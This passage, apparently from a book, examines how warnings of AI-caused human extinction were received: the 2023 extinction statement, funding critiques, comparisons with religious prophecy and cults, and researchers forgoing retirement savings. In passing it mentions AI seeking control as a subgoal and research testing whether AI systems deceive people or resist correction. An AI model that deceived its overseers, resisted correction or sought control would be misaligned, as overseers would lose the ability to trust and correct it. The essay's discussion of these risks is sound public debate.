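### Laughter in March, signatures in May

On 30 March 2023 a reporter at a White House briefing asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI. The words came from an article Yudkowsky had just published in Time. Krueger writes that the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, couldn't suppress her laughter, though she may have been laughing at the reporter's delivery as much as at the idea. That month more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed another Future of Life Institute letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies.

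Hinton announced at the start of May that he had left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun didn't sign. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #14: A Very Good Sentence* that "no one laughed" when a reporter raised the question at the White House again.

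The organisers wanted to influence governments and also to make it easier for experts to speak openly. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their preamble, which says that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* adds that the list of names should create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. Such common knowledge is a remedy for pluralistic ignorance, and it works much as Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm does, by showing everyone that everyone else has heard. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

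Hendrycks kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about the details could sign it. It therefore does not cover how likely extinction is, when it might happen or what anyone should do. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, acknowledged that the subject had gone mainstream, but objected that a global priority should be among humanity's most important and urgent problems. The linguist Emily Bender called the list of signatories "a wall of shame", according to PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*, and wanted people to focus on the harm companies were already doing. Duvenaud was heartened by that year's open letters, but noticed that people still dismissed the signatories as "weird nerds".

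### What changed the reception

Better arguments explain little of the change. Hinton's point that an AI would seek control as a subgoal was already in Bostrom's book. Hinton also had a newer argument, that thousands of copies of a digital system can share whatever one of them learns, while people have to teach each other slowly. That argument persuaded Hinton, but probably few of the officials who invited him to speak had considered it.

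Progress in AI mattered more. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had 100 million users within two months. Hinton was struck that a language model could explain why a joke was funny. For about fifty years he had expected the human brain to stay ahead of AI for the foreseeable future, but he now thought AI might overtake it within five to twenty years. People had laughed at the worry because they thought such machines were centuries away, and anyone who used ChatGPT could see that this reason had become much weaker.

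Yet the White House laughter came four months after ChatGPT and two weeks after GPT-4, its much more capable successor, and no comparable advance followed before the end of May. The big change in those two months was who was speaking. Clune called Hinton's warning a "thunderclap" and explained that people take notice when someone changes sides. They are right to, since a convert has considered both views and usually has something to lose. Hinton's former media handler at Google had cautioned him that the warning might overshadow everything else he had achieved. Even *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a letter in Ng's newsletter that compares the fear to old panics about elevators and recorded sound, acknowledges that this wave "has buy-in from prominent scientists".

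Respected speakers had not been enough in 2015, when Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking were already warning about AI. The most likely explanation is that progress in AI persuaded a few eminent researchers, and that listeners who had used a chatbot were readier to believe them. Two press briefings are weak evidence for this, but the timing fits. Greater credibility did not guarantee lasting attention. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had moved on. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the debate revived only after a resignation at Anthropic that September.

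### Money and closed networks

Some critics think the worry gained standing because rich people paid for it. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* attributes the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI to donations from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, investor Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed in 2022. The Logic's *Doom, Inc.* shows how organisers used famous names to attract others. In late May 2023, the president of the Future of Life Institute emailed a retired AI researcher in Mexico with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei".

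*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed sociological account of the field. Ahmed and colleagues studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions, and found that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. They sketch a student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career on the advice of people met through the forums and ends up building language models at a technology company. Members of the community have moved into industry, universities and policy organisations, and Ahmed and colleagues argue that outsiders need to understand the community's culture to judge its claims.

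A shared culture doesn't make the claims false, since most scientific fields have one, but it can make agreement weaker evidence. If the same few donors pay for the forecasts, the research and the advocacy, an outsider who finds ten organisations in agreement may be counting one judgement ten times. Navaie looked for independent checks in ten alignment papers and found none that cited a replication or an outside audit of its main claim. He coded this small pilot sample alone. It included no ordinary AI papers for comparison, so it can't show that alignment research is worse than the rest of the field.

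The sums were also small compared with corporate investment in AI, which came to more than $600 billion from 2020 to 2022. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* cites an estimate of 400 full-time AI safety researchers in September 2022, while a single AI conference the year before had drawn nearly 30,000 people. The money let a few hundred people work on the problem full time, so they had papers and proposals ready when politicians became interested. But money is a poor explanation for Hinton's worry, since he gave up a senior job at Google.

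In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) instead charges that the movement was driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Good evidence supports part of this charge. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done "more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", by helping DeepMind get early money from Thiel and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million for safety work.

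Others suspect the companies of promoting the fear themselves. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, sees talk of extinction as a way to "take all the air out of the room" and prevent action on present harms. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy replied that the fear is "a very anti-industry belief", because companies whose products might kill everyone should face very strict laws. Yampolskiy instead thinks that researchers' salaries and share options lead them to deny the danger.

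## The comparison with doomsday prophecy

Critics who don't attribute the fear of AI to money or marketing often attribute it to religion. They argue that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, and that warnings about AI deserve the same disbelief because they resemble those predictions. In the critics' view, the people who give these warnings are urgent, want converts, share a canon and a close community, and offer a choice between salvation and doom.

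Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, argues that religious prophecy and talk about AI go through the same six stages. It starts from a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the world to end.

| Stage | Religious prophecy | Talk about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen world | Sin and suffering | Ageing bodies and limited minds |
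| Prophecy | A warning to prepare | Technology will free people from their bodies |
| Tribulation | Famine, war and natural disasters | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| Threat to survival | A final battle between good and evil | A misaligned superintelligence |
| Rescue | God or a messiah intervenes | Researchers work out how to give AI the right goals |
| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom on earth | Abundance and digital immortality |

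Thelot concludes that policymakers need not worry much about the warnings, which mainly reveal "repressed ancient anxieties".

Someone who warns friends about AI can also look like an evangelist. Both believe that everyone they know is in danger from a powerful force nobody can yet see, and want listeners to rearrange their lives around it. Some people who share the fear admit the likeness. This likeness may help explain why friends sometimes respond with sympathy for the warner's state of mind, as they might to a missionary, without discussing whether the danger is real.

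### The record of failed predictions

The world has outlasted every date on the list except those still to come, but no list could show otherwise, because nobody survives to record a correct forecast of extinction. If somebody predicted extinction on each of 1,000 planets and 100 of the predictions were right, historians on the other 900 would all find that no such prediction had ever come true. Historians on the surviving planets would find the same if the number of correct predictions were zero or 500. An unbroken run of failures therefore provides little evidence about how often such forecasts are right. Philosophers disagree about whether survival is itself evidence that the dangers are rare.

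Even allowing for this bias, every prediction whose date has passed was wrong, which shows that people readily expect the end of the world for bad reasons. The bias doesn't apply to disasters that leave survivors, and warnings about those have a mixed record. Chemists were right about the danger to the ozone layer, but the influenza pandemic that officials feared in 1976 did not occur.

Even an unbiased record of 200 failed predictions would not reduce the chance of a success to zero. A common statistical method adds half a success and half a failure to the record before calculating the rate, which here gives 0.5 ÷ 201, or about 1 in 400. That is low, but it would be alarming as a chance of human extinction. The estimate also assumes that the AI warning is the same kind of prediction as the other 200.

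In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried other assumptions. He looked for reference classes, which are groups of past cases similar enough to the arrival of superhuman AI to suggest a starting probability. If AI is like the threats to human survival that scientists have already studied, such as asteroids, the average chance of extinction over fifty years is about 0.005%. If it is like earlier inventions that seemed threatening, the average is about 4%. If it is like the appearance of a much more intelligent species, the average is nearly 7%, because many large animals died out soon after humans reached them. Combining the classes in different ways gave him estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 by 2070.

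Yudkowsky calls this sort of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a comparison that suits it. He accepts that past cases are a good guide when they closely resemble the new one. For example, students who have always finished their essays the day before they were due should expect to do so again, even if they plan to finish the next one ten days early. He doubts that anything in the past resembles superhuman AI that closely. Freitas-Groff replies that the comparisons should start the discussion, not end it, and that they at least show which analogy a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low figure.

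His range is too wide to settle much, and he chose and weighted the cases partly by intuition. But few of the classes support putting the chance of doom above one half, and few support putting it at zero. A critic who classes AI warnings with the Book of Revelation is also making a choice and has to defend it.

Other critics draw the comparison with earlier panics about technology rather than with religion. algon33, in *The doomers were right*, lists usual examples such as television, coffee shops and textile machines, and disputes the claim that the worriers were always wrong. Power looms did destroy the livelihoods of many hand weavers. But a few examples of warnings that came true or failed don't show what share of all warnings came true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for a common pattern behind the many technological apocalypses people have expected, but accepts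 that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

### How much a resemblance proves

Thelot's stages fit asteroid impacts as well as they fit AI. Thelot's examples of the crisis and the rescue include an approaching asteroid and scientists who work out at the last second how to divert it. Asteroids are a real danger, and NASA has practised diverting one. Almost any warning of a preventable catastrophe will describe a threat, a period of trouble and a way out, so finding them is weak evidence that the warning is false.

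Thelot's stages also combine the views of two groups. Most of the material under the fallen world and utopia comes from people who look forward to superintelligence, while the material on the threat to survival comes from people who fear it. Combining them has some historical basis, since the Extropians of the 1990s included both groups and Yudkowsky moved from one to the other. But a person can fear a misaligned AI without hoping to live forever, as Hinton's case suggests.

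The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a well-known version of the charge in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that shares its title with Bostrom's book. He opened with physicists' fear, before the first atomic test in 1945, that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts, and if that energy made other nuclei fuse, the fire would spread around the world. The physicists assessed the danger by calculation, not by counting failed prophecies, and found that the hot gas would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it.

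Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), which retold Cegłowski's talk almost ten years later, quotes his remark that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers" and "completely inaccessible to experiment". The remark was fairer in 2016 than it is now, because researchers can test whether AI systems deceive people or resist correction. They still can't run the most important experiment, which would test a system far more capable than they are.

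Another way to tell a scientific warning from a prophecy is by how the people giving it behave. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one person in seven worldwide believed the end was near, some of them because of the Mayan calendar. Yet few of them seem to have taken out large loans they expected never to repay. Climate scientists who predict catastrophe, by contrast, gather evidence carefully and act as though they believe their predictions. By this standard many people who warn about AI are sincere, since some have given up good jobs. But sincere people can be wrong, and members of doomsday groups have given up good jobs too.

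### What people who expect the end want done

*End of world beliefs are common*, by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues, reports six pilot studies with 2,079 participants and a main survey of 1,409 Americans, who included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. About a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. The findings contradict another implication of the comparison with religion, that people who expect the end of the world are a passive fringe.

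Billet's team asked how soon people thought the end would come, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much influence they personally had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that each participant then read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk, which was economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including unregulated AI). Participants rated how serious the risk was and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget.

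People who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw greater risk and were more supportive of extreme measures, while those who thought a divine power would cause it were less supportive. These patterns remained after the team controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories. The researchers were puzzled that people who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk but were also more supportive of extreme action. Billet suggested to DW that people can bear distressing threats if they believe that their actions matter and that a utopia will follow.

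The survey can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes. Because the team deliberately recruited from particular religious groups, the one-third figure may not be exact for the whole country, and "the end of the world" can mean anything from extinction to a change of era. Even so, the results suggest that apocalyptic beliefs shouldn't all be treated alike. AI warners say that humans would cause the catastrophe and could prevent it, and in this survey such beliefs were associated with wanting to act. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* quotes Billet's view that apocalyptic beliefs have consequences whether or not they are accurate. That should worry critics as well, because people who wrongly believe the end is near may support unnecessary drastic measures.

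### A persuasive case that is probably wrong

Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine people in funny robes who come to the door and say that a UFO is on its way. A listener can take the inside view and examine their arguments, or take the outside view and judge them by how they look. He thought clever people were especially likely to argue themselves into trouble by taking the inside view.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, answered Maciej Cegłowski in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The reply accepts that looking like a crank is evidence against a person's claim. But it argues that if one apparent crank has no good argument that UFOs will land in Greenland, and another has a good argument that human-level AI will arrive within a century, a listener who has heard both arguments has little reason to keep considering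 how the two people look.

How much a persuasive argument should change a listener's mind depends on how often unsound warnings also come with persuasive arguments. Suppose that one warning of catastrophe in 100 is sound, meaning that the catastrophe will happen unless people act. Suppose also that 90% of sound warnings and 30% of unsound ones come with a persuasive argument. Out of 1,000 warnings, 10 are sound, and 9 of those are persuasive. Of the 990 unsound ones, 297 are persuasive. So only 9 of the 306 persuasive warnings are sound, about 3%. A listener who finds no mistake in the argument can still reasonably think the warning is probably unsound.

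A specialist who sees through more of the bad arguments learns more from a good one. If only 5% of unsound warnings persuaded her, the figure would be about 15%. A listener who finds 90% of both sound and unsound warnings persuasive learns nothing from being persuaded and stays at 1%.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes AI risk seriously, thinks most people are in that last position on most subjects. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he used the title phrase for refusing to be moved by arguments one can't reliably judge. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who wanted to rewrite ancient history, and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and after them the replies to the rebuttals. He escaped only by reading other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing but couldn't all be true. Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall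 of Atlantis and a meteor strike. Since then he has accepted what archaeology professors say and ignored contrary arguments, however good they sound.

Alexander thinks this is a sensible defence, because otherwise any swindler with a clever argument could talk people into anything. He suspects some educated terrorists never learned it. But he is glad a few people lack it, since only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

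His solution works less well for AI than for ancient history. Archaeologists agree that Velikovsky was wrong, so a layperson can defer to them, but AI researchers disagree about how likely extinction is. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5% or more, so a layperson who deferred to the median answer would be more worried than the listener in the example.

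A 3% chance can also be enough to justify precautions, so a warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. If a policy cut the chance of extinction from 3% to 2%, it would save 80 million of the world's 8 billion people on average, though it might also do harm, such as delaying medicines.

The answer depends on the starting figure of 1%, though, which is invented. Under the same assumptions, hearing a persuasive case roughly triples a small probability, so someone who began at one in a million would end at three in a million. Acting on chances that small is open to the sceptics' objection about the stranger who names a large enough disaster, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Freitas-Groff argues that AI risk is different because his averages range from about 0.03% to 4%, but someone who rejects his reference classes has no reason to accept those figures.

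### The accusation of cultishness

Aaronson's *Book Review* discusses a book by the journalist Tom Chivers about the rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong. Among other things, Chivers wanted to know whether they were "an unusually nerdy doomsday cult".

Several things support the accusation. Newcomers read a canon of long essays by Yudkowsky. Many members live in shared houses and work for organisations run by their friends, and some hold a winter solstice ceremony in place of a religious holiday. Many also believe that the fate of the world may depend on what a few hundred people do.

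The most serious evidence comes from people who left. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in 2021 that secrecy at the institute and constant talk of a coming catastrophe had contributed to her psychotic breakdown in 2017. That same year, Zoe Curzi described how Leverage Research, a small organisation on the edge of the community, had dominated its members' lives and left her afraid. Prosecutors have since brought murder charges against members of the Zizians, a splinter group that had fallen out with the main rationalist organisations.

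There is also good evidence against the comparison. A cult usually has a leader whom members can't contradict, but rationalists often contradict Yudkowsky in public, as Grace did over fire alarms. Taylor published her account on LessWrong, where it drew hundreds of comments and others from the same circles disputed her explanation. Members who take jobs at AI companies often keep friends who think such work helps to cause the catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio came to their fears after long careers in AI research, without joining the community.

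These accounts show that some small groups in and around the community treated their members badly. They can't show how common such harm is, because people who leave quietly and unharmed rarely write about it. Believing that the world is at stake probably made the mistreatment easier, because almost any sacrifice seems small by comparison, whether or not the belief is correct.

Even if the community were a cult, that would not be a reason to think that an AI with the wrong goals would be safe.

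### *When Prophecy Fails*

Critics of doomsday groups often add that believers never admit a mistake and only preach harder. This idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The three men and their paid observers had secretly joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from aliens. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first.

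No saucers came, and early that morning Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity then telephoned the newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. In his view, persuading others would make the failed belief easier to keep.

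*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with Festinger's notes, which the University of Michigan unsealed early that year, according to Bunk. Kelly found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. The book says that more than fifty editors and publishers received a warning letter in August 1954 and none printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a UFO magazine. The researchers' notes also describe followers pressing five teenage boys to accept that they were among only 144,000 people who would be saved.

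The researchers took an active part in the group they were studying. Riecken let the group treat him as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had just lost his job for preaching her prophecy, followed him and told him he had given up too much to doubt. Martin wrote the message about the light only after Riecken came back and declared that his doubts were gone. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group.

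Afterwards the group broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". She went on channelling messages for decades, but Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy in 24 volumes of her teachings.

Kelly's evidence is strongest on the early recruiting and the interference, either of which invalidates the book as a test of the theory. His evidence that the members stopped believing is weaker. Martin may have left the flood out of her teachings from embarrassment, and Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife ever recanted. Laughead later suggested that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted up, which sounds like the kind of excuse Festinger would have predicted. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed, and that the book's flaws weaken the idea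 of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion that borrows Kelly's title, adds that the psychologists behaved as the theory predicts, since they vigorously promoted their own prediction when it failed.

Studies of other groups mostly support Kelly's view of recruitment. A Pentecostal group studied in 1962 did not start seeking converts when its prophecy failed, and a Baha'i splinter group shrank and lost enthusiasm. Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less successfully after their predictions failed, though they still have millions of members. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) argues that scholars overestimate how often such groups survive because the survivors are easier to find. One influential review listed five groups as having survived a failed prophecy, but Kelly found that two had collapsed immediately, one had lost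 many members, and the fate of another was unknown.

So AI warners would not necessarily preach harder if they turned out to be wrong, but they may have trouble finding out. Martin gave a date, and her followers knew by morning that nothing had happened. Most AI warners give probabilities and no date, which is more honest but means that no particular day can prove them wrong. Drexler, who had no failed date to explain, took eighteen years to withdraw his warning about grey goo. Some critics already accuse AI warners of crying wolf, because companies keep releasing new models and no catastrophe follows. That is a fair complaint against anyone who said those models would be catastrophic, but not against someone who was talking about much more capable ones. Warners can make their claims easier to test by saying in advance what would change their minds.

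## Friends, family and plans for the future

Friends seldom tell someone who warns of a catastrophe that he sounds like a cult member. They are more likely to be kind, and Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, finds the kindness hard to take. He published a book on technology and the future of humanity in 2016, and his friends know how much time he spends on AI risk.

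### Sympathy heard as disbelief

Häggström writes on his blog, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, about what happens when a friend who doesn't share his view asks what he has been up to lately. He refuses to make the outlook sound better than he thinks it is, so the conversation gets darker. As it does, the friend shows more compassion and Häggström becomes annoyed, though he knows this reflects badly on him. He has described a danger to everyone, including the friend, but the friend responds with calm concern for how he is coping. A friend who believed him would be worried too, so he can tell that this one doesn't.

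Häggström has tried changing the subject. This keeps the evening pleasant, but he thinks AI risk is too important to pass up a chance to discuss it.

Häggström has also tried ignoring the questions about his feelings and talking about remedies. The friend then asks about China, Trump, or market forces. Häggström considers these valid questions and has no easy answers. Someone who wanted to solve the problem would work on them next, but a friend who doesn't think there is a problem can keep raising objections, win the argument, and conclude that a man without a workable plan is wasting people's time.

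The advocate's other approach is to tell the friend that he is talking about the world, while the friend is talking about the advocate's state of mind. He accepts that he might feel better if he thought about AI less, but he is offended by the idea that this would solve anything. When the friend keeps treating the danger as his personal problem, he replies that they both face it and have equal reason to do something. At least one of these conversations became unpleasant.

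Friends who dispute that they and the advocate face the same danger can't sincerely propose remedies for it. They do believe that someone they like is unhappy, so sympathy may be the only honest thing they can offer.

Häggström largely accepts this. He imagines a deeply religious friend who fears that a sibling will burn in hell for being in a same-sex relationship, and who asks him for advice that assumes hell is real. He thinks it would be very hard not to sound condescending. So he doesn't much blame his own friends for their condescension, though he suspects it is most of what bothers him. His analogy puts him in the listener's place, whereas the usual analogy with evangelism casts the person giving the warning as a missionary.

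Sympathy is sometimes the right response. *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024), a memoir by a Londoner who moved into AI policy, describes a dinner in 2021 at which a doctoral student in machine learning told Tobes that nobody in his lab took the danger seriously, and that this made him feel lonely and a bit crazy. Tobes commiserated, but privately wondered whether the pandemic lockdowns had more to do with it than AI did. A year later the student had left the PhD and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. His mood was separate from his forecast, a distinction that friends, like some therapists, can overlook.

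By Easter 2023 Tobes was the frightened one. After a family lunch he explained his fears to his parents, aunts, uncles and cousins, who looked concerned and perhaps a little confused. Telling them was a relief. He wanted them to know that he was scared, and they could respond to that without agreeing with him. Häggström, by contrast, wants his friends to discuss the danger itself.

### The friend who is half persuaded

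Some friends take the warning seriously but don't know what to do with it. In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, a writer calls a friend who has dropped out of medical school to work on pandemics and AI. The friend thinks there is about a ten per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. The writer already knew the argument from books and had treated it as an intellectual exercise. It felt real when the writer heard that the friend was considering not saving for retirement. Axios noted in 2026 that researchers' habit of talking in probabilities sounds foreign to most people. A decision about retirement savings may be easier to picture.

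The writer finds extinction hard to believe and dislikes much of the literature about it. But the friend knows more about AI and has often been right when the writer was wrong, so the writer decides to think disaster more likely than before. This is reasonable, but the friend's ten per cent estimate came partly from conversations with AI researchers, so the writer is also trusting strangers. The writer knows how to do a small part about climate change, but sees nothing obvious to do about AI and goes for a run. A commentator for Fortune (2026) similarly complained that a later public warning contained nothing she could pass on to a worried friend.

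### Choices that other people can see

A person can keep a belief about AI private until it affects their decisions about money, work or where to live. Tobes had seen how housemates react to such decisions before he made any himself. Early in 2020, one of his housemates read about a new virus on online forums and began carrying crates of tinned soup up to his room. Tobes and the others rolled their eyes. The housemate was right about the virus, but he would have lost little if he had been wrong, because he could still have eaten the soup.

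Other choices leave people worse off if the catastrophe never comes. At a party in 2022, a researcher working on how to give AI the right goals told Tobes that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Tobes spent the next few weeks wondering whether to cut his own contributions. He warns that his memory is only so-so, and in his title he exaggerates the story to no pension at all.

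*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an August article in The Atlantic, brought the practice to a wide readership. Soares told Wong that he didn't save for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, expected that by the time he could draw on a pension, everything would be automated and money might no longer matter, if people were still here at all. Elon Musk has also called retirement saving unnecessary, according to InternetUA's *Усі загинуть* ("Everyone will die", 2026), but he based this on a quite different forecast. Not saving for retirement is therefore poor evidence of what a person fears.

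*他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026) republishes in Chinese a Business Insider report in which Rob Price collected more drastic cases. A researcher Price calls Henry thinks there is about an even chance that AI will threaten all human life within a few years. He has sworn off dating to concentrate on preventing it, and he gives a third of his income to AI safety charities. He also planned a home shelter against engineered diseases, made from a pressurised tent and air filters, for under $10,000 including three years' food, and later turned to buying land in California for a more permanent one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has less money every year. Holly Elmore runs an organisation that campaigns for a pause in AI development, and the report attributes her divorce to a disagreement about AI risk. Price was looking for people who had changed their lives, so his cases can't show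 how many others with the same fears carried on as before.

Many people who fear a catastrophe carry on working in AI, which puzzles outsiders more than the shelters do. The blogger Goedecke gives two reasons why they stay. Many researchers think that humanity can survive in the long run only with the help of superintelligent AI, and if somebody is bound to build it, they may feel obliged to get there first. A sceptical friend may distrust this reasoning because it lets them keep a well-paid job.

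### When not saving follows from the belief

Suppose a worker is thirty years from retirement and can either spend $1,000 now or save it at 5% a year after inflation. If nothing goes wrong, the savings grow to about $4,320. The table shows that sum multiplied by the chance that the worker is alive to use it, assuming the same risk of extinction in every decade. In the last column, the employer adds a dollar for each dollar saved.

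| Risk of extinction in each decade | Chance of surviving 30 years | Expected value of saving $1,000 | With a matching $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $4,320 | $8,640 |
| 10% | 73% | $3,150 | $6,300 |
| 50% | 12.5% | $540 | $1,080 |
| 80% | 0.8% | $35 | $70 |

If a dollar is worth as much to the worker in old age as it is today, saving makes sense whenever its expected value is above $1,000. That requires a 23% chance of living to use the money, or 12% if the employer contributes. The friend in The Point, who puts the risk at 10%, should clearly go on saving. At a risk of 50% per decade, saving makes sense only if the employer contributes, and at 80% it doesn't make sense even then.

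The result depends heavily on the assumption about later decades. Someone may think that the danger lies in the next ten years, and that a world that gets through them will have learned to control AI or agreed not to build it. If the whole 50% risk falls in the first decade, the expected value is $2,160 and saving is clearly better, even without a match.

In October 2026 Soares said on a podcast that humanity more likely than not had less than a decade left. That doesn't settle what he should do with his money, because it leaves open how far above 50% he puts the probability and what he expects if the decade passes safely. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, accepts his reasoning, arguing that saving makes little sense for someone who truly believes there will be no retirement, and disputes only the premise. But Soares said only that this outcome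 was more likely than not, and people who give it the same odds could reasonably make different choices about saving.

The value of a dollar also depends on circumstances. The first savings are worth more than the table implies, because they keep an old person out of poverty. Tiarsmith points out that Americans with no savings would have to live on Social Security, which will average about $2,170 a month in 2027, and that someone earning $80,000 could forgo about $50,000 of employer contributions and growth in ten years. Savings are worth less to anyone who expects AI to make everybody rich, because they wouldn't need the money in those futures. Someone who thinks a donation now could help prevent the catastrophe would do better to donate the $1,000 than to spend it on a holiday.

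### The headlines

*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported the podcast remark soon afterwards, on 27 October, and quoted both the odds and Soares's statement, "I don't think it's inevitable." A 401(k) is an American workplace pension account. Soares left Google in 2014, and employees normally can't pay into such an account after they leave, so the ten-year gap is weaker evidence that he isn't saving than it seems. His statement that he doesn't save for retirement at all is better evidence.

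Other outlets turned the odds into certainty. Wilkins (2026) describes Soares as a "prolific doom-monger" with a "schtick" in the Futurism article *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, whose headline goes on to call him "so sure we're all going to die". Esposito (2026), writing for the personal finance site Moneywise, gave the figure of over 50% under a headline that contradicted it, *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity*. A year earlier, Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* had retold The Atlantic's story under the label "AI Death Cult". Price's report circulated in English as Briefly's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, a headline that doesn't mention Henry's donations.

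Some coverage avoids this. InternetUA gave Soares's estimate alongside Geoffrey Hinton's lower one of 10%, and explained that Soares wants governments to stop the training of very capable general-purpose models and favour narrow systems, such as those for cancer research. The subtitle of Wong's article described the people giving these warnings as "more panicked—and harder to dismiss".

Soares may still have gained from the attention. Within ten days his remark had reached readers of personal finance sites, who would probably never open a book about superintelligence. But many of them know him as a man certain of doom, and certainty is much easier to dismiss than a probability. Warners who do save for retirement are instead suspected of not believing what they say. The table shows why that is usually unfair. Even at a risk as high as 10% per decade, saving is worth three times as much as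 spending.

### Saving and having children anyway

Jeff Kaufman, a longtime donor in the effective altruism movement, sometimes talks to people who avoid retirement accounts because they expect either extinction or such abundance that they won't need the money. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) he argues that this is often a bad decision, at least in the United States, because even unusually gloomy or hopeful people have a large enough chance of wanting the money in old age to plan for it. The money is also easier to reach than people suppose, since savers can withdraw contributions from some accounts early without a penalty. The law also protects much of it in bankruptcy.

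Kaufman still takes the danger seriously. He and his wife Julia had given away half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they drew on their savings to give 81%. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* explains that they see a critical window for preventing disaster. This is consistent with his position on pensions, because he objects to giving up the advantages of a pension account for flexibility, whereas a donation pays for work he thinks is urgent.

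In November, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Both early replies favoured caution with money. One person wrote that even an 80% chance of dying within two years leaves a 20% chance of having a whole life to pay for. If the danger passed after those two years, an example contribution of $1,000 would have an expected value of about $860, or $1,730 with an employer match. So the advice holds for anyone whose employer matches contributions, and perhaps for others who would be poor without savings.

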